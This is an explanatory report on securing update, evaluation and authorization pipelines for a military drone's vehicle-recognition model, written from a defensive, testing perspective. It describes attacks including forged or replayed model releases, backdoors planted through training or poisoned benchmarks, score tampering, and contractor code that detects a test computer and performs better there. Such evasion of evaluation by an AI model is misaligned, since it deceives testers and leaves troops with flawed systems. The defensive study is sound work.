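If the enemy lengthens the interval to 850 microseconds, an engineer can raise the upper limit from 820 to 860. A reviewer comparing the old and new files would see one changed number. Testers could send pulses 799, 800, 860 and 861 microseconds apart to check both limits. A computer could also check whether the new range overlaps any other entry. If a friendly radar uses the same frequencies and intervals of 840 to 870 microseconds, the ranges overlap between 840 and 860, and the aircraft might mistake one radar for the other.

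If an attacker deleted the entry or changed "missile radar" to "friendly radar", the difference would be just as visible. Real mission data is more complicated, and entries can affect each other in ways that only a laboratory test reveals, but a specialist can still ask what each entry is for.

Comparing versions 14 and 15 of the vehicle finder would be much less informative. Retraining might slightly change nearly all of its 100 million parameters, and a reviewer could not approve the changes one by one because none has a meaning on its own. Retraining the model to recognize a new armored vehicle may also make it worse at recognizing an old one, whereas editing one radar entry leaves the others unchanged.

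A 24-hour deadline would still leave time for a lot of automated testing. A computer that processes 20 images a second could score a new model on 2,000 test images in 100 seconds, or on 200,000 in under three hours. Labelling pictures of a new vehicle, flying the drone and finding out why a score fell would take much longer. A backdoor could also still go unnoticed.

A program also has to decide which update rules apply to a model. The U.S. Air Force doesn't count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so the change requires no modification proposal. The Air Force is stricter with the operational flight program, the software that runs the equipment, and always tests changes to it against the support equipment. A new model artifact can alter every decision the vehicle finder makes, even though it looks like data. It would be safer to apply the stricter rules to model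 updates by default and keep a faster route for emergencies, with a deadline for completing the full tests afterward.

### How an update reaches the drone

The drone's update could go through the following chain. Real designs vary, and many details of military ones are not public.

- **Signing keys.** After the integrating contractor converts the model, it signs the release with a private key. An attacker who steals the key can sign a different model, and the drone will accept it. Keeping the key in a device that signs files but never reveals the key makes theft harder, but an intruder who controls the signing computer could still submit a bad file for signature.
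- **Distribution server.** The server stores releases and tells units which one is current. An attacker who controls it can't forge a signature, but can withhold a release or offer an old one.
- **Radio link or maintenance device.** A unit can send the release by radio or load it through a cable. An enemy can jam the radio or try to inject data, while someone with access to a maintenance laptop can infect it before it connects to the drone.
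- **Onboard verification.** The drone checks the signature with a public key that it already holds. If it checks only its operating software and treats the model as ordinary data, a forged model passes.
- **Activation.** The drone switches to the new model. If it switched during a flight, or after only part of the release had arrived, it could lose its vehicle finder at a bad moment.
- **Rollback.** If the new model fails, the drone returns to a previous one. An attacker may try to trigger this on purpose to bring back an old weakness.

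Sending a model to a drone by radio can take hours. At one byte per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters takes up 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. At 1 million bits a second, sending it would take about 13 minutes. At 50,000 bits a second, it would take almost four and a half hours, and the drone might land or lose contact first. The software should therefore be able to resume an interrupted transfer and verify the whole file at the end.

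Updating drones with a maintenance device is faster, but one device may serve every drone in a unit. DOT&E's January 2025 cyber test guidebook lists mission loaders, the equipment that transfers mission data to a weapon, and maintenance laptops as possible parts of the attack surface. An attacker who infects a loader could try to install a forged model on one drone after another. The attacker could also make the loader leave version 14 in place but display "version 15 loaded", so the crew would unknowingly report the wrong version.

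The drone should check the release's signature and report its model version itself, rather than rely on the loader for either. To report the version, it can compute the hash of the model it is running and sign a report of that hash with its own key. Headquarters could then compare the reported hash with the one testers recorded, even if the loader reported the wrong version.

The drone can keep two storage areas for models, running version 14 from the first while it writes version 15 to the second. Once the file is complete, the drone checks its signature, runs a few stored images through the new model and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The crew then switches versions while the drone is on the ground. If version 15 fails to start, version 14 is still available. The stored images test whether the processor runs the model correctly, but there would be too few to judge how well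 the model recognizes vehicles.

### Old, frozen and mixed versions

An attacker can do harm using only genuine, signed files. In a replay attack, the attacker offers the drone an old release with a known weakness. Pointing a registry back to an earlier model is a similar attack.

In a freeze attack, the distribution server keeps reporting version 14 as the latest long after the developer has released version 15 to recognize a new enemy vehicle. The attacker doesn't install anything, and nothing on the drone looks wrong because its files are intact and the server responds normally.

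Mixing files from different versions can cause targets to be mislabeled. Suppose that in version 14, class 12 means "tank" and class 13 means "truck". The developer adds "decoy" as class 12 in version 15, so "tank" becomes class 13 and "truck" becomes class 14. If an attacker delivers the new model with the old list of names, each with a valid signature, the model correctly outputs 13 for a tank but the operator's screen shows "truck".

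Accidents can cause the same problem. The U.S. Air Force guards against one form of it by requiring units to install mission data and the flight program together when both have changed. Some mixing of versions is unavoidable across a whole fleet. DOT&E reported that a new version of the F-35's maintenance and logistics software began reaching units in June 2024, but that the program didn't expect every unit to have it until sometime between July and November 2025. Different bases would therefore have been running different versions for more than a year.

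### Separate roles and expiry dates

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open design for resisting these attacks. Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine set out the ideas in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). They assumed that an attacker would eventually steal some key or break into the server, so they divided the authority to publish an update among four roles. For the drone, the expiry dates might look like this:

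| Role | What it signs | Where the key might be | Example expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the drone should trust for each role | Offline, split among several officials | 1 year |
| Targets | The name, length and hash of each approved file | Offline, with the release authority | 3 months |
| Snapshot | Which version of each signed file list belongs to the current release | On a protected server | 1 week |
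| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | On the distribution server | 1 day |

The drone first requests the timestamp. It checks the signature and expiry date, and rejects the timestamp if its version number is lower than that of the last one it accepted. It then fetches the snapshot named in the timestamp and the file list named in the snapshot, and checks each in a similar way. It downloads the model only after these checks pass, then compares the model's hash with the one in the file list.

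The version numbers stop replay, because the drone keeps a record of the newer version it has already accepted. The short-lived timestamp exposes a freeze, because a server that keeps repeating last week's response is sending an expired file. The snapshot prevents someone from combining file lists that the publisher didn't intend to be used together. The drone's model, class names and confidence limit should also appear in one file list, and the software should activate all of them or none.

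If an attacker steals only the timestamp key, they can keep certifying an old snapshot as the latest. This keeps the drone on its old model for at most a week in this example, until the snapshot expires. The attacker can't get a new model accepted without the targets key. TUF also allows a role to require several signatures, so a program could require one from the developer and one from the government's release authority before any drone accepts a model.

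Expiry dates are harder to use on a weapon than on an office computer. A drone may be out of contact for 40 days because its unit is hiding from the enemy. Its timestamp would expire after one day, but that shouldn't disable the model it already carries. TUF's expiry dates control which new updates a device accepts. When one passes, the drone can warn the crew that it can't confirm the model is current, and the commander can decide whether to use the old model or go without one.

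The drone also needs the correct date to check timestamps. An enemy might use false satellite-navigation signals to set its clock back, so that an expired timestamp looks valid, or forward, so that a valid one looks expired. A protected onboard clock would help, as would a rule against setting the clock earlier than the date of the last accepted update.

In August 2023 and again in July and August 2024, testers disconnected parts of the F-35's logistics system to see how flight operations would cope with a disconnection, whether deliberate or caused by an attack. DOT&E was still analyzing the data when it wrote its fiscal 2024 report. Testers could similarly disconnect the drone's update server to find out when crews notice that updates have stopped.

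Protection against replay can also block a legitimate rollback. New software often breaks old functions. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2025 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one version of the F-35's software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. If version 15 of the vehicle finder turned out to be worse than version 14, the developer would want to restore version 14, but the drones would reject the lower version number. The developer can instead publish version 14's files again as release 16, with new signatures from everyone who has to approve it.

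Government testers can try most of these attacks on a working drone without touching a contractor's network. They can try to install a genuine old release, withhold a new one, cut the power partway through loading, swap the class list or set the clock back. The program could supply releases signed with test keys to avoid risking the real ones. These tests would show how the drone handles bad updates, but not how well the contractor protects its keys.

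### The vendor as a possible insider

TUF assumes that the holders of the signing keys, as a group, want to publish good software. A vendor might not want to, or its customer might fear that it doesn't. That fear became public in 2026 in a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department, which wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, designated the company a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic sued, government lawyers argued in a March 2026 court filing that the company could disable its technology or alter a model's behavior before or during a military operation if it believed someone was crossing its limits.

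Anthropic denied that it could do this. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector work, said in a court declaration reported by WIRED that the company had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff couldn't log in to a Department system to change or disable a model during an operation. He said an update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider. In preliminary rulings that spring, a federal judge in California blocked the designation, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one. There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic ever altered a deployed model to obstruct the military.

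The two sides were partly describing different ways to alter a model. If the government and the cloud provider control the servers as Ramasamy described, Anthropic couldn't change a running model. Testers could check this without relying on either side's word by examining who has accounts on the servers and whether the model's hash has changed.

The government's argument is more persuasive for the next version. Anthropic trains the model, so it could train in an unwanted behavior before delivery, and neither the official approval nor the hash would reveal it. This doesn't show that Anthropic would do so. The same reasoning applies to every company that supplies a model whose parameters nobody can read, so the Department would still have to trust the supplier if it replaced Anthropic's models with another vendor's.

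A model might also refuse a request without sabotage, because its developer openly trained it to refuse such requests. Unlike a hidden trigger, a broad refusal like this would probably show up if testers gave the model realistic tasks before deployment.

The drone's vehicle finder is a simpler case than a language model in the cloud, because it runs on the drone's own processor and needs no connection to the developer. Requiring a government signature on every release would stop the developer from sending a new version without approval. That signature should cover the converted model that testers examined. The government should also keep a complete copy of the last accepted release, including the software needed to load it.

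The developer could still stop work. If it withheld version 15 in a dispute over payment or permitted uses, the drones would keep flying with version 14 while the enemy adapted to it, much as in a freeze attack. Neither the unit's maintenance crews nor a second signing key could fix that. The program would need the right to have another company retrain the model, and the training data and code to do it.

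## Test datasets and evaluation software as targets

Government testers score each new version of the vehicle finder before it reaches any drone. An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to change its score by tampering with the test images, their labels or the evaluation harness (the software that runs the model and computes its results). Troops would then get a model with a weakness that program officials believe they have ruled out. A dishonest contractor also has a motive to tamper, since a pass usually leads to payment.

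### Who may see which data

Under DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's 2024 test manual for AI-enabled systems, a program keeps four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Use | Where the data comes from | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model's parameters | Real or synthetic data | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting training settings | Same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
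| Test | Measuring what the finished model can do | May be the same population | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic operations | No item in common with the other three; includes new conditions | Testers, but not developers |

Testers can see much more than developers can. Test organizations also help write contract terms that give them access to the model's parameters and the developer's computing environment. They can use this access to check whether the developer's files contain independent test images. Comparing file hashes would find exact copies, but not a frame from the same video showing the same tank a second later.

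The way a program splits its data therefore matters. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing and dividing that portion between the developer and outside testers. If someone splits the drone's video at random, neighboring frames end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well on scenes it has memorized. Keeping all the frames from a flight on the same side of the split avoids most of this problem.

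The program manager and the operational and live-fire test organizations establish a trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test datasets. The test organizations must work with the agent to choose the independent test data and withhold it. The manual's procedures don't specify who may serve as the agent, or how the agent should protect the data beyond a general requirement for security. A program manager who wants the weapon to pass therefore helps choose one of the few parties who could leak the test data. The data would be safer with an agent whom the program office neither employs nor pays.

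The Department expects testers to insist on accrediting independent test data themselves, that is, certifying that the data is fit for a particular use. But when it published the guidebook in February 2025, it had not issued official guidance on how to meet its rules for checking datasets.

### Turning a failing score into a pass

Suppose the independent test dataset has 2,000 images, each showing one vehicle, and the pass mark is 90%. The model gets 1,760 of them right, so its true accuracy is 88% and it should fail. A pass takes 1,800, so an attacker needs to change only 40 outcomes. There are several ways to do it:

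| Attack | Images affected | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Change labels to match the model's wrong answers | 40 | 1,800 / 2,000 = 90.0% |
| Delete images that the model got wrong | 45 | 1,760 / 1,955 = 90.0% |
| Add easy images that the model gets right | 400 | 2,160 / 2,400 = 90.0% |
| Leak images and labels to the developer, whose model memorizes them | 334 | 334 + 88% of 1,666 = about 1,800, or 90.0% |
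| Loosen the rule for a correct answer | None | Depends on the number of near misses |

To raise the score by changing labels, the attacker has to know which images the model gets wrong, which requires a copy of the model or a file of its answers. Changing 40 labels at random in a two-class test would probably lower the score to about 86.5%, which would suit an enemy who wants to delay a good weapon. Adding images may attract the least attention, because the Department wants independent test datasets to grow over time.

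*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) demonstrated a deliberate version of the leak on six datasets. A model owner who knew some of the audit records built training data around them, and the resulting models scored well in the audit but badly on other data. The models were simple decision trees, but an image detector can also memorize pictures.

The harness usually counts a detection as correct if the model's box overlaps the true box by enough. The standard measure divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 by 20 pixels and the model's is 15 pixels too far to the right, they share 25 × 20 = 500 pixels and cover 800 + 800 − 500 = 1,100, for an overlap of about 0.455. Someone could turn this miss into a hit by lowering the limit from 0.50 to 0.45. A program needs to protect both the scoring code and the data, since *RewardHackingAgents* (2026)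 found that locking the code by its hash did not stop leaks of test data, and restricting access to the data did not stop tampering with the scores.

### Confidence intervals and a second test set

Testers often report a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in the choice of test images. For a score s on n images, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

With the correct labels, the model scores 88%, with an interval of 86.6% to 89.4%, so it clearly fails. After the attacker changes 40 labels, the interval is 88.7% to 91.3%, which excludes the original 88%. The formula treats the false labels as correct, so the interval doesn't reveal the tampering. A program could require the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. The model would then need 1,825 correct answers, and the attacker would have to change 65 labels instead of 40.

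A second set of 2,000 untouched images would give a score of around 88%. But chance alone can make the scores on two untouched sets differ by almost two points, so the usual statistical test would detect the gap only about half the time. With 500 images in the second set, the test would detect it about one time in five.

Scoring each kind of image separately makes concentrated label changes easier to see, as it does with false training labels. For example, the first set might contain 100 images of tanks under camouflage nets, of which the model recognized 45. If the attacker changed all 40 labels in this group, its score would rise to 85%. Another 100 such images would score near 45%, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

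A second test set is also a good check for leaks, because a developer who memorized the first set gains nothing on the second. A separate copy of the original labels is more useful against altered labels, as it is on a labelling platform. Neither measure helps if the harness is corrupt, because a lower overlap limit can inflate the score on any images. To check the harness, testers can give it a file of answers whose correct score they know, or have another team write separate scoring code.

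Even an untampered test can miss an attack on a few chosen objects. In *OVIG* (2026), an attack that manipulated an image model's training succeeded on all ten targets, while the model's accuracy fell by only 0.08 points.

### How many labels are wrong already

Accidental errors can hide an attacker's false labels in test data, as they can in training data. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) reports that Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, including 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on the full ImageNet set. Rankings changed only when the researchers raised the share of mislabeled images, because larger models had learned to reproduce systematic errors from their training data.

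*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives a higher error rate for ImageNet, 11.1%. The pictures are old, so the difference probably comes from stricter checking. At that rate, 222 of the drone's 2,000 test labels would be wrong, and a perfect vehicle finder would score 88.9% and fail. Military experts labelling vehicles should do better, but even a 3.3% error rate would mean 66 wrong labels, enough that another 40 could go unnoticed.

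Test sets built from older ones can have higher error rates than the originals. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high in sets derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself, assuming that the two models used for the comparison behave similarly on the original and derived sets. Similarly, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong answers in older language-model tests reappeared in newer ones after people had come to treat them as settled.

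Someone who wants to delete difficult images from the drone's test set can plausibly claim that they are mislabeled. Benchmark designers often find hard images by keeping the ones that models get wrong, and this also collects images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, had no correct label among the accepted answers. But in another, ImageNet-A, the rate was about 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. A program therefore can't assume that a hard image is mislabeled. It should have experts judge each image without seeing the model's answer, and the images they review should include some that the model got right.

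Contamination, the presence of test data in a training set, is harder to count because developers often keep their training data private. It can also let an attacker plant a backdoor in the model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a published test set and a developer who trains on it to get a better score. The attacker designs the data so that training on it both improves the score and plants the backdoor. In a weapon program, the test dataset that developers and testers share would be most exposed to this attack, since developers already have a copy.

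### The Department's evaluation tools

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) manages the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, which develops testing software for the whole Department. According to Checkmaite, a JATIC product that brings the other tools together, the program has funding from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2029. A briefing, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), limits JATIC to testing models, starting with image classification and object detection, so the drone's vehicle finder is the kind of model it was built for. Several of its tools could also distort a test if someone used them carelessly or dishonestly:

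| Tool | Purpose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| RealLabel | Finds possible label errors from a model's answers | Correcting only labels that the tested model disagreed with |
| DataEval | Finds duplicates, outliers, bias and changes in the data | Deleting rare disguised vehicles as outliers |
| Terminus | Splits data into training, validation and test sets | Putting frames from one flight in several sets |
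| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Adds realistic disturbances to images | Making the disturbances too mild |
| Armory | Tests models against known attacks | Leaving out the attacks that work |
| Gradient | Produces PowerPoint reports from test results | Editing a slide after the scoring |

RealLabel can bias the score if testers use it with the vehicle finder's own answers. It might flag all 240 images that the finder got wrong, and many of the corrections would raise the score, while wrong labels that matched the finder's answers would stay. Testers can reduce this bias by using an unrelated model and reviewing a sample of the images that RealLabel didn't flag.

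DataEval's outlier tool is meant to help test engineers find bad data. But the Department requires independent test datasets to include new conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. The tool may flag an image of a tank under a strange net as bad data even though the image belongs in the test.

### When the model attacks the tester's computer

The harness has to load the contractor's files to score a model, and some model formats can run code as they load. Contractor code can also run through JATIC's tools, which share an interface called MAITE. In MAITE, the model, the dataset and the metric that scores the answers are all Python objects, so the contractor may supply the code that passes images to the model and returns its answers. That code runs on the tester's computer.

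If the model and the evaluation software run in one Python process, malicious code could read the correct labels from memory and return them as the model's answers, or replace the function that computes accuracy. It could also save the test images for the developer to collect, or leave malware that lowers the score of a competitor's model tested later.

Testers can prevent most of this by keeping the model and the labels on separate computers:

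1. Prepare a clean computer with no internet connection, and copy the model and the test images to it. Give the images random names, since a name like "tank_0412" reveals the answer.
2. Run the model and save only its boxes, class names and confidence scores, in a simple text format.
3. Move that file across a one-way link to a second computer, which rejects anything that isn't in the expected format.
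4. Score the answers there. The second computer holds the labels and never opens the contractor's files.
5. Erase the first computer before testing another model.

The contractor's code would still have access to the images, so it could hide information about them in its output, for example in the last digits of the confidence scores. Rounding the scores and withholding the raw output from the contractor would limit this. The code might also detect that it is running on a test computer and perform better there. Testers should therefore repeat part of the test on the drone's own processor with the converted release, which they need to do anyway because conversion can change the model's outputs.

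Checkmaite's *Remote Inference with Ray Serve* explains how to run a model as a separate service, which could be a starting point for this design. But it presents the service as a way to deploy models, not as a security measure, and separating two pieces of software doesn't by itself stop one from attacking the other over the network.

Little public security guidance exists for these tools. Checkmaite is designed for users to bring "arbitrary models and datasets", but its introduction gives no advice on isolating a model they don't trust. *PAIT KERAS 301*, an advice page from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends vetting outside models and loading untrusted ones in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. DoD's *DevSecOps Enterprise Container Hardening Guide* has an appendix of cybersecurity requirements for software containers, which can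 make the harness's own software harder to attack, but testers still have to decide what the contractor's code may access. More specific guidance may exist on JATIC's main code site, which CDAO limited to people with military, government or affiliated research-center email addresses.

### Using the same images again and again

Even if nobody steals an image, a small independent test dataset loses value with repeated use. With 500 images, a model whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 9% chance of scoring at least 90% by luck. If a developer submits 20 versions that are no better, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 90% is roughly 85%. With 2,000 images, the chances are about 0.3% for one version and under 6% for 20. Real versions share many errors, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by luck. Using each score to choose the next change raises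 that chance again.

A developer can also use the scores to learn what is in the test set. A version of the model that labels every vehicle a tank would get a score equal to the share of tanks in the set. Testers would notice that, but they might not notice a version that behaves differently only in snow. If its score changed, the developer would learn that the set contains snow scenes and could collect more of them, without improving the model for other conditions that troops will face.

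Reporting only a pass or a fail reveals at most one bit of information per test, compared with about 11 bits for an exact score out of 2,000. But developers need details to repair a model, and CDAO considers test results critical for deciding what data to collect and label next. A reasonable compromise is to give developers full results on the shared test dataset and only a pass or fail on the independent one.

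Testers could also divide the 2,000 images into four sealed batches of 500 and open one for each major version. This would keep most of the images unseen after the first test, but it would widen the interval around a score of 88% from about ±1.4 points to ±2.8. CDAO advises testers to save data for future use, because they will "almost certainly" get the split between training and test data wrong the first time. If the drone program used all 2,000 images in its first test, it would have to collect and label new ones before it could run another test on images the developer hadn't already learned from.

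## Where the authorization boundary is drawn around a machine-learning system

Before a unit can fly the drone, a government official has to accept the risk that an enemy could attack its computers. This authorizing official approves a specific list of components, and the line around them is the authorization boundary. If the boundary stops at the drone, the official may approve a model without learning much about the labelling firm, the image archive or the computers used to train it.

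### What the boundary settles

The US military approves its computer systems under the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the drone, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. Prepare: the program lists the drone's components and the information they handle, and the authorizing official settles the boundary.
2. Categorize: the program rates the harm if an enemy read that information, altered it or made it unavailable.
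3. Select: engineers choose security controls from a government catalogue, such as logins, encryption and file-integrity checks. They can adjust the list if they record each departure in a security plan.
4. Implement: engineers build the controls into the drone and its support equipment.
5. Assess: an assessor checks whether the controls work.
6. Authorize: the official reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses, then approves the drone, approves it with conditions, or refuses. The approval is an authorization to operate, or ATO.
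7. Monitor: the program watches for new weaknesses and reviews the controls at least once a year.

Every component inside the boundary has an owner, a set of controls and an official who is accountable for the remaining risk. If the maintenance laptop that loads the drone's software is inside, the drone program must keep it patched and the assessor must examine it. If the laptop belongs to a depot with its own boundary, the drone program can inherit the depot's controls, relying on them without operating them. The official accountable for the drone then sees the depot's paperwork, or perhaps only a summary of it.

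Inheritance can go several layers deep. Suppose the program retrains the model on a hybrid cloud, which combines public and private machines. The cloud company may already have an authorization from FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the whole government. Under the Department of Defense's July 2025 guide to tailoring cybersecurity for AI, the Defense Information Systems Agency can add military controls and issue a provisional authorization, and the program's own official can build an ATO on top of that. Each official relies on the previous one for matters such as locked server rooms, and none of them has to examine any infrared images.

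### Model, data and infrastructure

The Department of Defense divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, the hardware and software that host the model and monitor its security. The boundary goes around the infrastructure:

| Part | Position | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure that runs the model | Has the authorization boundary | An ATO |
| Model, defined as an algorithm and a dataset | A component of the larger system | A cybersecurity assessment, but no ATO |
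| Infrastructure for developing and training models | A separate environment | Its own authorization |
| Other systems that exchange data with the AI system | Outside the boundary | An interconnection security agreement |

For weapons, including autonomous vehicles, the program takes the weapon through all seven steps and adds the model's assessment to the weapon's package. If the drone's onboard processor has already been assessed as a component, the model's evidence goes into the same package as the processor's, and neither the processor nor the model has its own ATO.

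The Department's definition of a model includes its training data, but the drone's training images stay with the developer and the archive. Half of what the Department calls the model therefore never enters the authorization boundary, although the whole model is supposed to be inside it. The program can put documents about the images in the package, but an assessor who examines the drone won't find the images themselves.

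The guide is also advisory, so the military services can meet the underlying policy in other ways. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems in operation, but the Department wants their owners to use it during upgrades and annual reviews.

### Assess Only

The shorter process for components is called Assess Only, and the version for models is called Assess and Incorporate. The drone's team would choose the controls that apply to the vehicle finder, check the model and data against them, and collect the results. The evidence should include a software bill of materials, scan results, test results, change records, and an account of where the model came from and how the developer trained it. An assessor reviews this evidence with the drone's own package, and the authorizing official decides whether to authorize the whole system.

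This spares a program from treating every model file as a separate computer system. But the Department of Defense concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough. One official might accept a sentence naming the labelling firm, while another might ask for every labeller's original answers.

Authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division of responsibility can lead them to overlook an attack. If the vehicle finder misses tanks under a certain camouflage net, the official may reasonably leave that to the engineers and testers. But a dishonest labeller could have caused the misses on purpose, which would make them a security problem.

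The Department also wants officials to see any entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws that apply to the system. This would help with the PyTorch loading flaw of April 2025, which had an entry, but not with a backdoor planted in one weapon's model, which would have no entry because only the attacker would know about it.

### Three boundaries for the drone

The program could draw the authorization boundary in at least three places. In this example, the government runs the retraining computers, and the labelling firm works on its own.

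| Boundary | What the official can see | Who has to agree | What comes in unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone and its deployed model | Onboard computer, delivered model files, loading equipment | Program office, operating unit, one authorizing official | All the images, labels and training behind the model |
| The drone, its model and the retraining pipeline | Also the returned video, the archive, the retraining computers and the registry | Also the owners of the archive and registry, and the officials who approved them | The first training of the model, the general image model it started from, the labelling firm's work |
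| The whole development environment | Also the labelling platform, the simulation supplier and the contractor's conversion of the model | Also each company, through its contract | How the general image model's publisher trained it, the cloud company's hardware |

Of the twelve components in the drone's inventory, the first boundary includes two, the second six and the third nine. The publisher of the general image model and the scene in front of the camera are outside all three. The independent test dataset should also stay outside, because putting it on the developer's computers would defeat its purpose.

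The narrowest boundary is closest to the Department's scheme. An assessor could confirm that the drone rejects unsigned models, that nobody can quietly raise the confidence limit, and that the model's hash matches the one testers recorded. If a labeller had marked tanks as trucks in the training data, the model would still pass all these checks. The rule about interconnection agreements might not help either. The drone receives its model from a maintenance laptop and never exchanges data with the training computers, so a program could argue it needs no agreement with their owner.

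If the boundary included the retraining pipeline, the assessor could ask who chooses the frames for labelling, how long new images stay in quarantine, and who can change the registry's "production" pointer. Since the drone's model changes often, these questions matter more than another inspection of the aircraft. But if 20 programs use the archive, its owner can't run it under 20 different sets of controls. The archive would probably keep its own boundary and the drone program would inherit its controls, so the middle boundary would cover less in practice than it does in the diagram.

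The widest boundary depends on companies that also serve other customers. The Department of Defense's authorization policy covers the systems and clouds used to develop models for the department. It less clearly covers a company that trains a model on its own computers and then sells it to the government. Security clauses in the contract usually govern those computers instead.

The government has recently weakened its checks on those clauses. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, outside assessors were due to start inspecting many contractors on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Department paused this phase in July. In September, the Department told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts and solicitations but keep the baseline security duties. It cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification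 for small businesses, a heavy cost for a small labelling firm.

For the drone, the pause removes an outside check on companies that a narrow boundary also excludes. This probably weakens protection against poisoning only modestly, because the certification mainly concerns keeping sensitive information secret. An assessor would have checked the labelling firm's logins, which makes accounts harder to steal, but not its labels.

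### When another system reuses the approval

If the Army wants to put the same vehicle finder on a ground robot, the policy of reciprocity lets the robot program reuse the drone program's evidence instead of repeating the work. The robot's official still has to make an authorization decision. The Department of Defense requires a review of whether the test results, authorization documents, acquisition records, and development process and team meet the requirements of the new use.

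The model's hash, bill of materials and file scan would carry over to the robot because they don't depend on the platform. The evidence on recognition and physical access would not, because a robot sees tanks from the side and an enemy may be able to walk up and connect a cable to it. A careful official would accept the file scan and ask for new tests of recognition and physical access.

Reciprocity can't supply evidence that nobody collected. If the drone's boundary excluded the labelling firm, the official authorizing the robot inherits that gap. Later officials may also be reassured by the number of earlier approvals. Suppose a thorough look at the training process has a 30% chance of exposing a bad dataset. Five independent looks would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵), but five officials who all rely on the report from one look still have only a 30% chance.

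The evidence package should therefore list what the first assessor didn't examine. The robot program could then spend its money examining the labelling records instead of scanning the same file again. The Department warns that failing to share results would slow the adoption of AI, and this list takes almost no effort to share.

### Whether new parameters reopen the approval

When version 15 of the vehicle finder replaces version 14, nearly every parameter may change while the drone's computer and radio stay the same. The Department of Defense says that adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization". The cybersecurity team still has to assess the model and should scan for vulnerabilities each time a model is added. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and a change in the system's "risk posture" should lead to a new authorization.

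The Department of War's February 2026 cyber manual requires testers to assess changes in risk from recurring software releases and from new or changed components inside the boundary, for fielded weapons as well as those in development. A new set of parameters should therefore lead to an assessment, but it usually doesn't need a new ATO.

If each new version of the model needed its own authorization, which took 60 days, and the developer produced a version every six days, ten versions would be waiting for approval at any time. The drones would be using a model two months old against an enemy who had changed tactics since.

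The weak point is the test of "risk posture", because a scan wouldn't reveal a new backdoor in version 15 of the vehicle finder. The official would see no change in risk and would have no reason to reopen the approval. By contrast, a scan would probably reveal a network service added in a new version of an ordinary program, and the official could ask about it.

A program can avoid relying on scans alone by agreeing beforehand on events that send a version back to the official. The Department already considers it essential to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into operation. The drone's retest triggers, such as new labelling staff or a 2-point loss since the last full test, could also count as these events. The program could add a new image source or general image model, a change to the class list or the confidence limit, and a decision to let the model keep learning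 after delivery. The Department recognizes that continued learning changes the model's attack surface.

Under such an arrangement, the official would in effect approve a way of making models within limits, and each version would need only a record that the developer stayed within those limits. This is faster than approving every version and safer than assuming that new parameters are harmless. But the official would need good evidence about the retraining pipeline, which the narrowest boundary doesn't provide. A bribed labeller could also poison a version without causing any of these events.

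### Continuous authorization and the 2025 replacement

An ordinary authorization to operate (ATO) usually lasts no more than three years. A continuous authorization (cATO) has no fixed date by which the program must reapply. Instead, the authorizing official relies on ongoing monitoring data and can withdraw approval if the risk rises. For a cATO, the Department of Defense requires, among other things, continuous monitoring and an active defense against intruders. As of July 2025, it had not yet set criteria for AI systems.

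Monitoring an AI system includes looking for departures from its trained behavior, junk inputs meant to influence its output, and hostile queries. The Department points out that an attacker can also flood the monitoring to make it expensive. In some cases, an official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, as long as the reasons are on record.

Continuous monitoring works better for servers than for the drone. A server can report a strange login within seconds, whereas the drone may be out of contact. If a marked tank set off a backdoor, the monitoring would record only a truck, identified with high confidence, and someone would have to learn from another source that it was a tank. Monitoring the archive and registry would be more useful, since a replaced file or a moved pointer leaves a record before any drone takes off.

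On 24 September 2025, the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework (Friedman, 2025, *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring*). The Department criticized the old framework's static checklists and manual work. The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten principles include automation, continuous authorization, inheritance and the reuse of assessments across systems.

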